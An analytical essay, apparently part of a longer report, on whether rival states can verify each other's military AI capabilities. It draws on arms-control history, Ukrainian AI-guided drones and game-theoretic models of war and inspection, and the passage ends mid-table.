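# Can Rival States Verify Each Other's Military AI Capabilities?

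## What must a state learn about a rival's military AI?

Military AI is software that armed forces train on data for tasks such as picking out vehicles in drone footage, steering a munition over its last kilometre, summarising intelligence or proposing targets to a commander. States care how much of it their rivals have because they have long based decisions to arm, seek allies, threaten or give way on estimates of the other side's strength. For most of the last century, analysts built those estimates largely from objects they could count, such as tanks and missiles. Strength in AI lies partly in files, and outsiders can learn very little about it by counting them.

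China's missile silos show what counting can do. In 2021 several non-governmental groups revealed three new silo fields with room for up to 320 launchers, according to Korda (2026) in *The Pentagon’s (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*. Korda's own team at the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington research group, was one of those groups. Torode, Chen and Kawoosa (2026) reported for Reuters, in *China is building launch pads near its nuclear missile silos*, that satellite images have since revealed more than 80 launch pads in the desert near the silos.

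Satellite images leave some questions open. The Pentagon judges that China has probably loaded more than 100 of the silos, but Korda's team has not found enough evidence in commercial images to confirm this. The Pentagon may be relying on spies or intercepted signals. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates the whole stockpile at about 600 warheads. The team's table in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) comes with a list of unknowns, including how many silos China will fill and how many warheads each missile will carry. But because the silos do not move, anyone who doubts how many there are can buy an image and count them again.

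The part of an AI-guided drone that recognises targets can be a small file. YOLOv8n, a mainstream program for finding objects in images, is a 6.3-megabyte file, about the size of one or two photographs. *Field-deployable lightweight YOLOv8n for real-time detection and counting of Maize seedlings* used it as the baseline for a system that counts young maize plants from the air. An army's targeting model may well be larger, but it would still take only seconds or minutes to copy, and its size and format would not show whether it detects seedlings or tanks.

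A rival would want to know five things about either weapon:

- existence: whether the other side has it at all
- quality: how well it works, and against which defences
- quantity: how many there are
- readiness: how many would work if war began tomorrow
- speed of expansion: how many more could follow within months

Satellite pictures are enough to establish that the silos exist and, for the most part, how many there are. They also give some warning of expansion, because construction takes years, but they leave readiness in dispute. Pictures may show the airframes of AI-guided drones, but they can't show whether the drones carry a guidance model or how good it is, because that depends on software.

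### Strength and obedience

Governments and researchers use the word "verification" for two different tasks. Capability verification means establishing how strong a rival's forces are, whether or not any treaty limits them. Compliance verification means establishing whether a rival keeps to an agreed rule, such as a cap on the computing power that may go into training one model. (Computer scientists have a further use of the word, for checking that a program behaves as its designers intended.)

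Work on AI treaties deals with compliance. In *AI Verification*, Mittelsteadt (2021) defines AI verification as determining whether countries' AI systems meet their treaty obligations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) looks for tools that give one party more confidence that the other is following the rules. A state can pass such a check and still keep everything else about its AI hidden, as Mittelsteadt's proposal shows.

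Suppose a treaty requires that a human make every decision to fire. Inspectors could check compliance by reading all the software in a military drone, but no army is likely to allow that. Mittelsteadt instead divides the drone into subsystems. Some become "verification zones", which inspectors may open. The rest, including the operating system, stay closed as "quarantine zones", and inspectors assume that AI could be running anything inside them. The subsystem that releases the weapon goes into a verification zone, where inspectors read its code and trace where its commands can come from. They can certify the drone only if every firing command leads back to a human operator and none can come from a quarantine zone. This confirms that a person gives the order to fire, but inspectors don't learn how often the drone finds a camouflaged tank, because the software that finds targets is in a quarantine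 zone.

A state can know how well a rival's weapon works without knowing how much control humans have over it. A defence source told Janes (2026), a publisher of military information, that Ukraine used more than 10,000 Hornet munitions against targets inside Russia in three months of 2026, most of them with AI guidance and targeting. Russian officers presumably now know roughly how well the Hornet works, but they cannot tell from the wreckage whether a human approved each target.

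Verifying compliance and verifying capability also call for different degrees of certainty. For compliance, Mittelsteadt borrows a standard from Paul Nitze, a former US deputy secretary of defense, under which verification is good enough if it catches any militarily significant breach in time for the other side to respond. Capability verification has no such threshold, because a planner who wants to know who would win a war can always use a better estimate.

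In nuclear arms control, checking a rival's compliance overlapped with judging its strength, which may be why people treat the two tasks as one. Some of the treaties between Washington and Moscow required each side to report the number, types and locations of its treaty-limited weapons (Baker, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, 2023), and strength depended largely on the number of weapons. The overlap is smaller for AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) says verifiers should aim to rule out undeclared computing clusters and undeclared large-scale work on declared ones. A verifier who did both would know a good deal about how much computing a rival does, but much less about how well the resulting models perform in combat.

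### Watching with and without permission

Unilateral monitoring means watching a rival without its cooperation, using satellites, intercepted signals or spies. The silo counts above are an example. Cooperative monitoring is done with the rival's permission, through measures such as inspections, overflights or data exchanges. According to Baker, some US–Soviet arms limitation treaties relied on satellites, and presumably on spies, while others added declarations and on-site inspectors.

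In cooperative monitoring, one party, the verifier, examines the system of another, the prover. When two rivals inspect each other, each is both prover and verifier. The access that a prover gives to prove its claims may also show an enemy how to beat it, and much of the interest in cryptography comes from the hope of proving one fact while keeping the others secret.

Rivals can also agree to share information without limiting their arsenals. Such steps, which include advance notice of military exercises, are called confidence-building measures, and they reduce uncertainty. They are easy to enter and revoke, and some last even when relations worsen. *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2024) points out that Russia kept sharing information about missile launches with the United States during its invasion of Ukraine. Confidence-building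 measures matter more now that formal treaties are scarce. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026.

Shoker and colleagues would like states to exchange the results of tests on their AI models. Without some empirical check, they argue, a state could exaggerate or understate its AI capabilities, and a rival would have little evidence to check the claim against.

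### Where the strength lies

A state would look first at the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. YOLOv8n, a small object-detection model, has about three million of them, while the largest language models have trillions. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. Training a very large model leaves a physical trace, though the finished file does not, because it takes thousands of specialised chips, which need a building and a great deal of electricity. Training a small model leaves hardly any trace. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS that draws on dozens of interviews with officials and manufacturers, reports that Ukrainian companies train small models on small datasets so that they run on cheap chips and engineers can retrain them quickly. An engineer who loads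 new weights onto a drone changes what it can do without changing how it looks.

Military model weights also have close civilian counterparts. Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones* (2025) reports that Ukraine trained publicly available AI models on classified battlefield data. A rival can download the same public models, but not what the extra training added. Shoker and colleagues see the same problem in large language models, where developers can adapt one base model to very different uses, so knowing that someone has the model doesn't reveal how they intend to use it.

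A model's weights are useful in battle only with other software that feeds them camera images and turns their output into steering. This software and the data behind it are a separate source of military strength. CSIS describes standalone modules that fit anything from a small drone to a gun turret on a ground vehicle. Each is a compact chip with software on it and sometimes a camera. CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of drone strikes from around 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. These figures deserve some caution because many of the people CSIS interviewed make or use the systems. But even half that improvement would make a drone with the module far more valuable militarily than an otherwise identical drone without it.

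Drone guidance modules are physical objects, so they leave traces in contracts, shipments and factories. In July 2026, the drone maker Skyfall and the autonomy company Auterion began delivering 50,000 Shrike drones with a terminal-guidance module to Ukraine, an Auterion representative told Janes (2026). An outsider can learn the quantity from such a report, but not the software version, which the maker can change after delivery. Ukrainian developers also encrypt the software on board, because an enemy who captures a drone can copy the hardware within weeks.

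Data is harder still to observe. One Ukrainian non-profit, OCHI, gathers video from more than 15,000 frontline drone crews, according to War Room (2025), the online journal of the US Army War College. Civilian sources only partly match such an archive. Developers also collect footage from social media, but few civilians film camouflaged armoured vehicles from the angle of an attacking drone. The rest of the layer is ordinary technology, since the cameras and chips have civilian uses and much of the computer-vision code is open source.

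The remaining place is dormant capacity, meaning factories, computers or staff that are not now producing arms but could switch to doing so. Factories and data centers are visible from above, and outsiders can sometimes estimate how much power they draw. But an owner can change what they are used for without outsiders seeing it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which studies devices that would enforce rules on AI chips in hardware, raises the possibility that nominally civilian computers could do forbidden military work and that civilian drones could be converted to military use. It adds that the size of this problem is hard to predict. States may trust their intelligence services to find every site that matters, but some dangerous military uses of AI may have no easily detected site.

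Militaries sometimes use civilian small drones as weapons. Ukrainian forces fly the Chinese-made DJI Mavic, a consumer model. Adding an explosive, a release mechanism, a sensor or a radio relay turns the same airframe into a different military tool. Training people is not much of a bottleneck either, since CSIS estimates that it takes between half an hour and a day for drones with autonomous features.

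All this makes the speed of expansion very hard to judge. Ukraine built nearly two million drones in 2024, and its forces began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced ones that year, about 0.5% of the total. By the summer of 2026, a single delivery programme covered five times as many AI-enhanced drones. Even a perfect count of AI-guided drones at the end of 2024 would have given a rival a poor forecast of this growth.

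### What a nuclear inspector can measure

Nuclear technology also has civilian uses, and material and equipment for power stations can serve a weapons program. Inspectors can deal with this overlap because the material is distinctive. Baker explains that obtaining weapon-usable uranium or plutonium is the hardest step in making a bomb, and that both elements are relatively rare and give off radiation. Tracking the material is therefore a large part of tracking the weapons.

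Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, give an example from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked like it from outside. Inspectors used a radiation detector to tell them apart, because the two missiles carried different arrangements of warheads and so gave off different patterns of neutrons. Neither side had to trust the other's word, because trained experts on both sides could check the instrument and agree on what a reading meant.

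Fujimoto and Benz, of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, argue that AI has no equivalent. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to break neural networks into components that humans can understand, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that experts everywhere would accept as conclusive. The argument is mainly about harm, since no inspector can measure in advance whether a model will escalate a crisis. It also applies to a model's strength, which is hard to measure partly because of factors outside the model. CSIS reports that Ukrainian target recognition works at about one kilometre on average in combat and at up to two in the best conditions, and that developers must keep updating the models as the enemy gets better at evading them. The range depends on the weather and, unlike a neutron count, on what the other side has learned since the last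 update.

Computing power is the most promising candidate for a common unit, since chips are physical and their use can be counted. Fujimoto and Benz suggest, as a hypothesis for others to test, that the amount of computing may track risk more closely in military systems than in AI generally. The small Ukrainian models fit this hypothesis poorly, because they add a great deal of military value on very little hardware. Baker is more hopeful, and thinks that with enough preparation the foreseeable difficulties of checking AI treaties would be no worse than those that nuclear inspectors overcame. But that judgement is about verifying compliance with rules on training that uses industrial quantities of specialised chips, the setting where AI most resembles a nuclear program.

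For smaller, more portable kinds of military AI, biological weapons may be the closer precedent. Laboratories worldwide can do the relevant research, private companies carry out much of it, and most of it has peaceful uses. Fujimoto and Benz note that the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, still has no formal verification system after decades of negotiation, and they expect military AI to be harder to verify.

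## Why does it matter if rivals cannot read each other's strength?

Before going to war, two governments could in principle agree on whatever border or concession the war would end in, and save the lives and the money. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argues that they often fail to do so partly because each government knows things about its own strength that its rival doesn't, and has reasons to misstate them.

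### How a bargain disappears

Suppose states A and B dispute a territory worth 100 to each of them, and a war would cost each side 10. Fearon treats war as a lottery that both sides pay to enter, in which the winner takes everything. If both believe that A would win with probability 0.6, A expects 60 from a war, less the cost of 10, so it will accept any settlement that gives it at least 50. B expects 40 less 10, so it needs at least 30, which leaves up to 70 for A. Any division that gives A between 50 and 70 therefore works. In general, if A wins with probability *p*, and the costs of war to A and B are *a* and *b* as shares of the prize, the bargaining range runs from *p* − *a* to *p* + *b*. It is as wide as the two costs added together. (Fearon assumes that leaders don't enjoy gambling and that they can divide the prize, if necessary by paying each other in money or other concessions.)

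Now suppose the two sides disagree about their chances of winning. A puts its chance at 0.7, so its minimum demand is 60. B puts its own chance at 0.6, so its minimum is 50. The demands add up to 110, so no division of 100 satisfies both. Political scientists call this mutual optimism.

The two sides can disagree a little about their chances and still reach a deal. Their estimates of their own chances should add up to 1. Here they add up to 1.3, and no deal is possible because the excess of 0.3 is larger than the combined cost of war, 0.2 of the prize. If B had put its chance at 0.45, the minimum demands would have been 60 and 35, and a deal would have been possible.

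The less costly war is, the smaller the disagreement about strength that can prevent a deal. *The More Dismal Science* (Lindsay, 2024), a paper on military automation, points out that the bargaining range must shrink if AI lowers the costs of war for both sides. With costs of 5 each instead of 10, even the smaller disagreement in the example would rule out a deal. Lindsay doubts that the costs of war will be low in practice, since both sides in Ukraine use drones in a war of attrition.

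Avoiding war depends more on rivals reaching similar estimates than on those estimates being accurate. If A's true chance of winning were 0.3 but both sides believed it was 0.6, they would still prefer a settlement to a war. Even rough capability verification could therefore be worth having if both sides believed it.

### Why rivals don't compare notes

Fearon gives three reasons why two states might disagree about who would win. Leaders may believe their own nationalist rhetoric. Analysts with the same facts may reach different conclusions, because war is complicated. Or one side may have private information, meaning it knows something relevant that the other doesn't. Only private information can make fully rational states disagree, because on the usual definition of rationality, people with the same evidence should arrive at the same probability.

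But private information alone doesn't explain war, since the two sides could share what they know and reach a bargain. Fearon argues that they don't because each has an incentive to mislead the other. A weak state gets a better deal if it passes for a strong one, so rivals discount any claim of strength that a weak state could make just as easily. A strong state may want to hide its strength, because an enemy that knows why it would lose can prepare countermeasures.

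Both problems arose before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew how much a decade of reform and training had improved its own army. Most historians think Japan would have accepted a compromise, but the Tsar's government, confident of its strength, made no real concessions over Korea or Manchuria. The Russians had no reason to believe Japan if it said its army was good, and explaining how it planned to win might have spoiled the plan.

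An army that has just retrained its targeting models is in a similar position. It knows from its own trials how well they work, but a rival would discount its claims, and a convincing demonstration might show the rival how to evade the models.

Some historical evidence suggests that doubt about a new weapon leads to fighting. *Learning When to Fight* (Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa, 2026) cites Tchaouchev's study of fifteenth-century gunpowder artillery, which found that uncertainty about how well cannons worked increased conflict at first, and that conflict declined once battles had shown everyone what cannons could do. Fearon notes that a rising state may even seek a war to prove that it is stronger than others think.

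### Deterrence

A state deters an attack by threatening something worse in return, which works only if the potential attacker knows of the threat. Ignorance therefore harms deterrence only when the attacker underestimates what the defender can do or how willing the defender is to do it. If the attacker overestimates the defender, deterrence gets stronger, which is why states bluff.

China's entry into the Korean War shows what happens when an attacker underestimates its opponent. In November 1950, United Nations forces under American command were advancing through North Korea towards the Chinese border. *Feigning Weakness* (Slantchev, 2010) reports that the American command estimated it faced at most about 70,000 Chinese "volunteers", against more than 440,000 UN troops. China had moved over 300,000 soldiers into the mountains. They hid during the day, and any unit that had to march in daylight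 had orders to stand still when aircraft appeared. The UN offensive began on 24 November, and a mass Chinese counterattack shattered it. The strategist Thomas Schelling, whom Slantchev quotes, wrote that the surprise gave China "stunning tactical advantages but no prospect of deterrence".

China's hidden army was a clandestine capability, a military ability that loses much of its value once a rival knows about it and can counter it. If American commanders had found the troops, they could have bombed them. Jon Lindsay argues that much of military AI will also be clandestine in this sense, because many plans for using it depend on speed, stealth and surprise. He expects deterrence to fail more often if AI makes a state stronger without reducing its rivals' uncertainty.

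Rivals can also misjudge willingness to fight, which scholars call resolve. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned Germany that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warning had little effect on Berlin. Automation may make resolve harder to judge. A government that sends drones may be using its most effective weapon, or it may be unwilling to lose soldiers, and Lindsay points out that the target can't tell which. Capability verification would not help, because inspecting the drones would not show how many casualties their owner would accept.

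### Balancing

States balance against a dangerous power by arming or by forming alliances. Unlike deterrence, which depends on what one potential attacker believes, balancing also depends on what third countries believe. A small state with two powerful neighbours has to decide which is the greater threat. If it can't tell how good either one's military AI is, it may join the wrong side or wait too long to choose. If it underestimates a neighbour, it will be unprepared, and if it overestimates one, it will waste money and perhaps alarm other states.

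The same ignorance makes it hard for a state to know how much to arm. In a separate paper on arms races, Fearon describes an early mathematical model by Lewis Richardson, in which each state builds weapons at a rate that depends partly on how many the other side has. A state that can't observe that number has to guess, and a cautious planner will probably guess high. If both sides guess high, they will arm faster than their actual arsenals justify.

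Chicago Policy Review's *Causes of War*, which summarises research by Muhammet Bas and Robert Schub, treats secret alliances as a rational source of mutual optimism, because each state counts on a partner the other doesn't know about.

A state deciding whether to balance against another needs to know the other's motives as well as its strength. Belgium does not arm against French nuclear weapons because it does not see France as hostile. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager, 2010) starts from the observation that states often change alliances, build arms or strike first when they come to believe that others are hostile. When a state makes these choices, not knowing a rival's motives can be as harmful as not knowing its strength.

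In Baliga and Sjöström's model (*The Hobbesian Trap*, 2011), ignorance of motives alone produces an arms race. Two leaders each choose between an aggressive act, such as buying new weapons, and a peaceful one. Suppose a leader who is aggressive towards a peaceful rival gains 4, and a peaceful leader facing an aggressive rival loses 41. Each leader also loses some amount between 0 and 40 by being aggressive. All amounts in that range are equally likely, and each leader knows only their own.

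One leader in ten has a cost below 4 and will be aggressive whatever their rival does. Fear of facing such a leader makes any leader with a cost below 7.7 aggressive too. Now almost one leader in five is aggressive, which frightens leaders with still higher costs, and the process continues until every leader chooses aggression. Nine in ten would have preferred peace if they could have been sure the other side would choose it too. They could not learn what the rival wants from an exact count of its weapons. But Baliga and Sjöström show that if true aggressors are rare enough, even costless messages can make peace almost certain.

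### Why states keep each other guessing

States also create private information themselves. *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War* (Meirowitz and Sartori 2008) models two states that begin with no secrets, invest in their militaries, and then bargain. In these models, the states have an incentive to keep each other guessing about exactly how strong they are, even though this creates a risk of war.

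A state can't easily stay certain of its rival's strength when it can't observe its rival's investment in arms. Suppose B were sure how much A had armed, and offered A a settlement to match. There would be no war, so A could secretly build less, accept the same settlement and keep the money. B can work this out, so it can't be sure how much A has armed.

States may also spend resources to learn their own strength, and keep the answer secret. Gibilisco and colleagues say Russia held its 1999 Zapad exercises partly to judge how aggressive its foreign policy should be. In their model, one state makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and the other can first spend resources to learn its own strength in private.

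Suppose that a war could be worth anything from 30 to 70 to the second state, with all values equally likely. If its rival thinks it hasn't run any tests, the rival will offer 50, the average, and the state would accept. But a secret test has an even chance of showing that war is worth more than 50, in which case the state should refuse the offer and gain 10 on average. The test is therefore worth 5, and the state will run it if it costs less than that and the rival is still expected to offer 50. The rival's hard bargaining makes the test worthwhile, because an offer of 50 leaves an untested state indifferent between accepting and fighting, which is when information is most valuable.

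Gibilisco and colleagues find that war is most likely when it is moderately expensive for a state to test its own strength. If tests cost too much, nobody runs them, so neither side has private information and there is no war. If tests are cheap, the rival assumes that the state has run them and adjusts its offer. At a moderate cost, the rival doesn't know whether the state knows its own strength, and may base its offer on a wrong guess.

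Slantchev adds a reason for a strong state to pose as a weak one. In a crisis, a strong state gets a better deal if its rival thinks it is strong, but if war comes anyway, it would rather have been underestimated. In his model, a state makes a demand, and a rival that refuses must decide whether to pay for extra forces before the fighting starts. Those forces are worth buying only against a strong opponent. A strong state will therefore sometimes make the same modest demand as a weak one, accepting a worse deal so that its rival will be unprepared if they fight. Slantchev offers this as an explanation of China's secrecy in 1950.

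American officials had taken the absence of visible Chinese preparations as a sign that China would stay out, but by this logic it was weak evidence. An absence of visible preparations would be even weaker evidence for military AI, where a serious programme may leave little to see.

In some models, including Meirowitz and Sartori's, the result is peace if states can reveal their strength perfectly. In *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War* (2015), David Lindsey gives states a free and fully credible way to reveal what they know, but finds that both strong and weak states may decline to use it, because an uninformed enemy may choose the wrong strategy. Before invading Sicily in 1943, the Allies persuaded German commanders that a large army was ready to attack Greece. The army didn't exist, but Germany moved forces away from Sicily. Germany overestimated the Allies' options, so in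 Lindsey's account war can follow from overestimating an enemy as well as from underestimating one.

Lindsey also describes how proof did prevent a battle. In 1862 a Confederate army of about 24,000 surrounded a much smaller Union garrison at Munfordville, Kentucky. The Union commander, John Wilder, suspected a bluff and refused to surrender until he had seen the army for himself. A Confederate general let him ride along the lines and count the guns, and Wilder gave up. The Confederates could safely show him their army because their advantage was its size, and knowing the size didn't help Wilder resist. But if an army's advantage is that it can recognise camouflaged vehicles, an enemy that learns how the recognition works can change its camouflage.

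### Can ignorance keep the peace?

Rivals are nearly always uncertain about each other, but most of the time they are not at war. In *War Is in the Error Term*, Erik Gartzke therefore argues against Fearon that the conditions Fearon describes are necessary for war but not sufficient. In Gartzke's view, whether a particular crisis ends in war is largely a matter of chance. Removing private information would remove one cause of war, but knowing that rivals have private information does little to predict when they will fight.

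Some scholars go further and argue that uncertainty makes states cautious. The long-standing consensus was that evenly matched states, whose wars are the hardest to predict, were the most likely to fight. Chicago Policy Review's *When Does War Transpire?* (2017) summarises research that rejects this view for considering two states in isolation, when other countries may also affect the outcome. This is a good reason to doubt that unpredictable wars are especially likely, but it is less relevant to secrecy. If two states both think they have an even chance of winning, they are uncertain about the outcome but agree on the odds, so in Fearon's model they can settle.

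Uncertainty can make states more or less aggressive, depending on how they react to a tough opponent. In Baliga and Sjöström's arms race, each leader wants to be aggressive if the other is, so uncertainty can frighten both into aggression. In a game of chicken, each wants to back down if the other won't, so uncertainty can keep the peace by deterring aggression for gain. Gibilisco and colleagues also find conditions under which more uncertainty means less war, but only when the uncertainty is largely about what a war would cost the state. When it is about relative military capability, which verification would measure, more uncertainty leads to more war.

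The case for opacity is stronger when a state is weak, since revealing the weakness may invite an attack. *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* considers a country with two enemies, one inclined to attack if the country is weak and the other inclined to strike first if it is becoming strong. Revealing either weakness or growing strength would provoke one of them, so under some conditions the country does best to stay ambiguous about its strength.

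Ambiguity can even replace weapons. In *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008), a small power that refuses inspections gets some of the protection of weapons of mass destruction without building them, so it has less reason to build them. But the big power may act on a wrong guess. A state that relies on being overestimated is safe only while its rival would rather leave it alone than attack before the state gets stronger.

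### War between well-informed rivals

Perfect knowledge would not end war, because states may be unable to make promises that bind them later, which Fearon calls a commitment problem. Suppose A and B will divide 100 this year and 100 next year, and the winner of a war takes everything from then on. Each side loses 10 if they fight. A would win with probability 0.3 this year, but 0.9 next year.

If B fights now, it expects 70% of 200, less 10, which is 130. If it waits, a war next year would be worth nothing to it (10% of 100, less 10), so A will be able to demand everything. Even if A hands over the whole 100 this year, B gets only 100 in total and would do better to attack. A expects only 50 from that war. Both would do better if A also left B 40 next year, but A would have no reason to keep that promise when the time came.

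Fearon observes that preventive war happens partly because the two sides agree about their relative power, so better information about a rival's growth could make such a war more likely. This risk matters for military AI because strength may shift quickly, as the fivefold growth in deliveries of AI-guided drones to Ukraine suggests.

A large advantage from striking first causes a similar problem. If the prize is the original 100, and A would win with probability 0.75 if it attacked first but only 0.5 if B did, then A needs at least 65 to keep the peace and B needs at least 40, which again adds up to more than 100. Fearon doubts that this has often been enough to cause a war by itself, but it narrows the range of possible deals and so makes other problems harder to solve. Powell (2006) argues that even wars over things that states can't divide are really caused by commitment problems.

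### Would better prediction remove private information?

If an AI system could use satellite images, intercepted signals and data from past battles to forecast who would win a war, rivals might agree on the odds without inspections. How well this would work depends on why they disagreed.

Forecasting would help most where analysts have the same facts but find them too complex to interpret. Good forecasts might also restrain overconfident leaders, if they listen. But forecasts can miss the most important factors. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, most analysts predicted a quick Russian victory (Debs, 2024, *Assurance and Self-Assurance under Power Imbalance*). By one widely used index, Russia had about five times Ukraine's material capabilities. A forecasting system that relied on such figures would probably have made the same mistake.

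Debs also shows how two rational states can both be hopeful despite such a gap. The stronger state hopes its enemy will collapse in the first battle, while the weaker one hopes to survive that battle and outlast an enemy that lacks the will to go on. A forecast could settle that disagreement only if it measured the resolve of both sides.

Private information is harder to remove. A forecaster can infer some secrets from the traces they leave, but a state that knows its rival is doing this can hide the traces or plant false ones. If Meirowitz and Sartori are right that states benefit from keeping each other guessing, states will try to defeat better forecasts. Jon Lindsay also argues that easier prediction makes data and human judgement more valuable, and that automated forces may make battles more chaotic. Both effects would limit what a forecast could settle.

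AI could even add to private information, because the same tools can predict the performance of a state's own forces. A military that can test its plans in realistic simulations needs fewer exercises to learn how strong it is, and its rivals may never find out about the simulations. In the model of Gibilisco and colleagues, the risk of war rises from zero if the cost of such learning falls from prohibitive to moderate. The risk falls somewhat if learning becomes so cheap that everyone assumes it has happened, but not to zero.

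Rivals would also have to believe the same forecast. Each government has a reason to publish one that overstates its own army's strength, so the other side has a reason to ignore it. A joint forecast would avoid this problem, but it would need both armies' test results and war plans, which each side is trying to keep secret.

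## Why do states refuse the inspections that would reassure their rivals?

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that states seldom let inspectors in because inspectors who can confirm that a state is obeying a limit usually also learn things that would help a rival defeat it. They call this the transparency–security trade-off. Inspections could otherwise remove the fear of cheating, which is the usual explanation for why rivals don't agree to limit their weapons. Without an agreement, two rivals may both buy weapons and end up no stronger relative to each other. Arming is then wasteful for the same reason that war is, since they could have agreed to stay where they were and kept the money.

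### A floor and a ceiling

In one model, states A and B bargain over a prize in a series of rounds. B can secretly invest in arms, and A can respond with war, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. A has some chance of catching B through unilateral monitoring. B can raise that chance by admitting inspectors, but what they see may also help A in a war.

Without a deal, B arms so that it can demand a better settlement. It also keeps inspectors out, because A could use what they learned to fight better. A already assumes that B is arming, so B doesn't refuse inspections to hide that. A refusal to admit inspectors is therefore weak evidence that a state is hiding forbidden weapons, and Coe and Vaynman think American officials wrongly took Iraq's refusal as a sign of such weapons before the 2003 war.

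Under a deal, A gives B a better settlement for as long as it doesn't catch B arming. A deal that B won't secretly cheat on is possible if

δ[λ + τ(1−λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ[W−V]

where:

- δ is the value today of a payoff of 1 in the next round
- λ is the chance that an investment in arms succeeds in a given round
- τ is the chance that A detects an investment that has not yet succeeded
- S is what the two sides gain in total from the deal, compared with what would happen if it collapsed
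- k is the cost to B of investing for one round
- W is what B would get from a conflict once it was newly armed
- V is what B would get if A caught it cheating and ended the deal

The left-hand side is the most that B can expect to lose by cheating, and the right-hand side is B's temptation to cheat. A can offer B a reward of up to S. B loses the reward if it succeeds in arming, because everyone then sees the new weapons, or if it fails and A detects the attempt.

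Suppose the prize is worth 1 in each round and δ is 0.9, so that the whole stream of rounds is worth 10. A war now would give A 7 and B 2 and destroy the remaining 1, so S is 1. A newly armed B would get 7 from a war, so W−V is 5. Let k be 0.05. If B's arming has a 0.1 chance of success in each round, the temptation is 0.40, and A must be able to detect cheating with a probability of at least 0.38. If the chance of success is 0.2, the temptation is 0.85 and the probability of detection must reach 0.93. (In the full model S, W and V can change along with λ, so holding them fixed is a simplification.)

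With these numbers, if arming succeeded one time in four, B would arm even if detection were certain. Coe and Vaynman exclude such cases by assuming that rounds are short and allow little arming. They then prove that if inspections revealed nothing else of military value, some level of inspection short of perfect would always support a deal. The assumption suits battleships, which took years to build, but it is less safe for software weapons, which a state might finish and copy to thousands of machines before its rival could respond.

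The trade-off also limits how much inspections can reveal. Once A's inspectors have been inside, A may do better by attacking with what they learned than by keeping the deal. B can also expel the inspectors and arm openly. A deal has to offer both sides at least as much as these alternatives, and there is only 10 to share. In the example, when λ is 0.1, inspections can add up to about 0.56 to the value of a war for A before the deal fails. When λ is 0.2, they can add only about 0.06. Faster arming therefore requires closer inspection but also reduces how much military advantage A can gain from inspections before the deal fails.

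No deal is possible when the minimum inspection that would reassure A is more than B can safely allow. Suppose λ is 0.1 and the access needed for a 0.38 chance of detection would raise the value of a war for A from 7 to 8. Any inspection good enough to reassure A would also tempt it to attack, so B would refuse. Coe and Vaynman get similar results when both states can arm and inspect each other. In that case, a severe trade-off for either state is enough to prevent a deal.

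### Three tests of the theory

Coe and Vaynman looked for the trade-off in three settings with different periods, weapons and kinds of state. They argue that in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, inspections thorough enough to satisfy Washington would also have exposed how Saddam Hussein protected himself, when the United States was trying to overthrow him.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships in the Washington and London naval treaties without inspections, because spies and newspapers could follow a ship's construction for years. They reached no such agreement on aircraft or armies. Factories could switch from civilian to military aircraft, and conscription could quickly enlarge an army, so only inspectors could have checked a limit. Britain resisted inspections partly because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low. It had promised to defend France against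 Germany, and ministers feared that France would stop believing the promise if it saw what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard".

In two Cold War cases, the United States and the Soviet Union reached agreement after less intrusive verification was proposed. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on missiles and bombers, with inspections, and the talks failed. The SALT I agreements of 1972 succeeded without inspections because satellites could by then count launchers, and the negotiators limited silos and submarines instead of the missiles inside them. In the talks on intermediate-range missiles, the United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then concluded that it couldn't accept them on its own territory. The two sides agreed on a treaty in 1987, after the United States proposed inspecting a single missile factory with a sensor that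 would reveal little about the permitted missiles made there.

The arms races in these three settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. That figure measures how much arming took place where the trade-off was present, not how much the trade-off caused. For instance, Moscow had another reason to reject the 1964 freeze, which would have preserved the Soviet Union's disadvantage in numbers of weapons.

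### Which technologies can inspectors check?

Better satellites may only partly explain SALT I. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, point to a change in the rockets. In the early 1960s, Soviet space rockets and long-range missiles used the same boosters and launch sites, so checking a missile freeze meant inspecting the space programme as well. A decade later, the missiles stood in silos, while the space rockets were larger and flew from well-known launch centres, so American analysts could easily tell them apart.

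Vaynman and Volpe sort technologies by distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones. It depends on what the technology looks like, how states develop and deploy it, and how fast they can convert a civilian version. Inspectors must look more closely when the uses are harder to tell apart. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. An inspector is likely to come across more unrelated secrets when the technology is more widely used.

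They scored 24 weapons technologies as high or low on each dimension. Five of these changed position over time, which makes 29 episodes:

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | 2 episodes, including long-range missiles since 1970. Few obstacles to a deal. | 16 episodes, including warships, aircraft and artillery. Deals rely on intelligence or on restricted inspections. |
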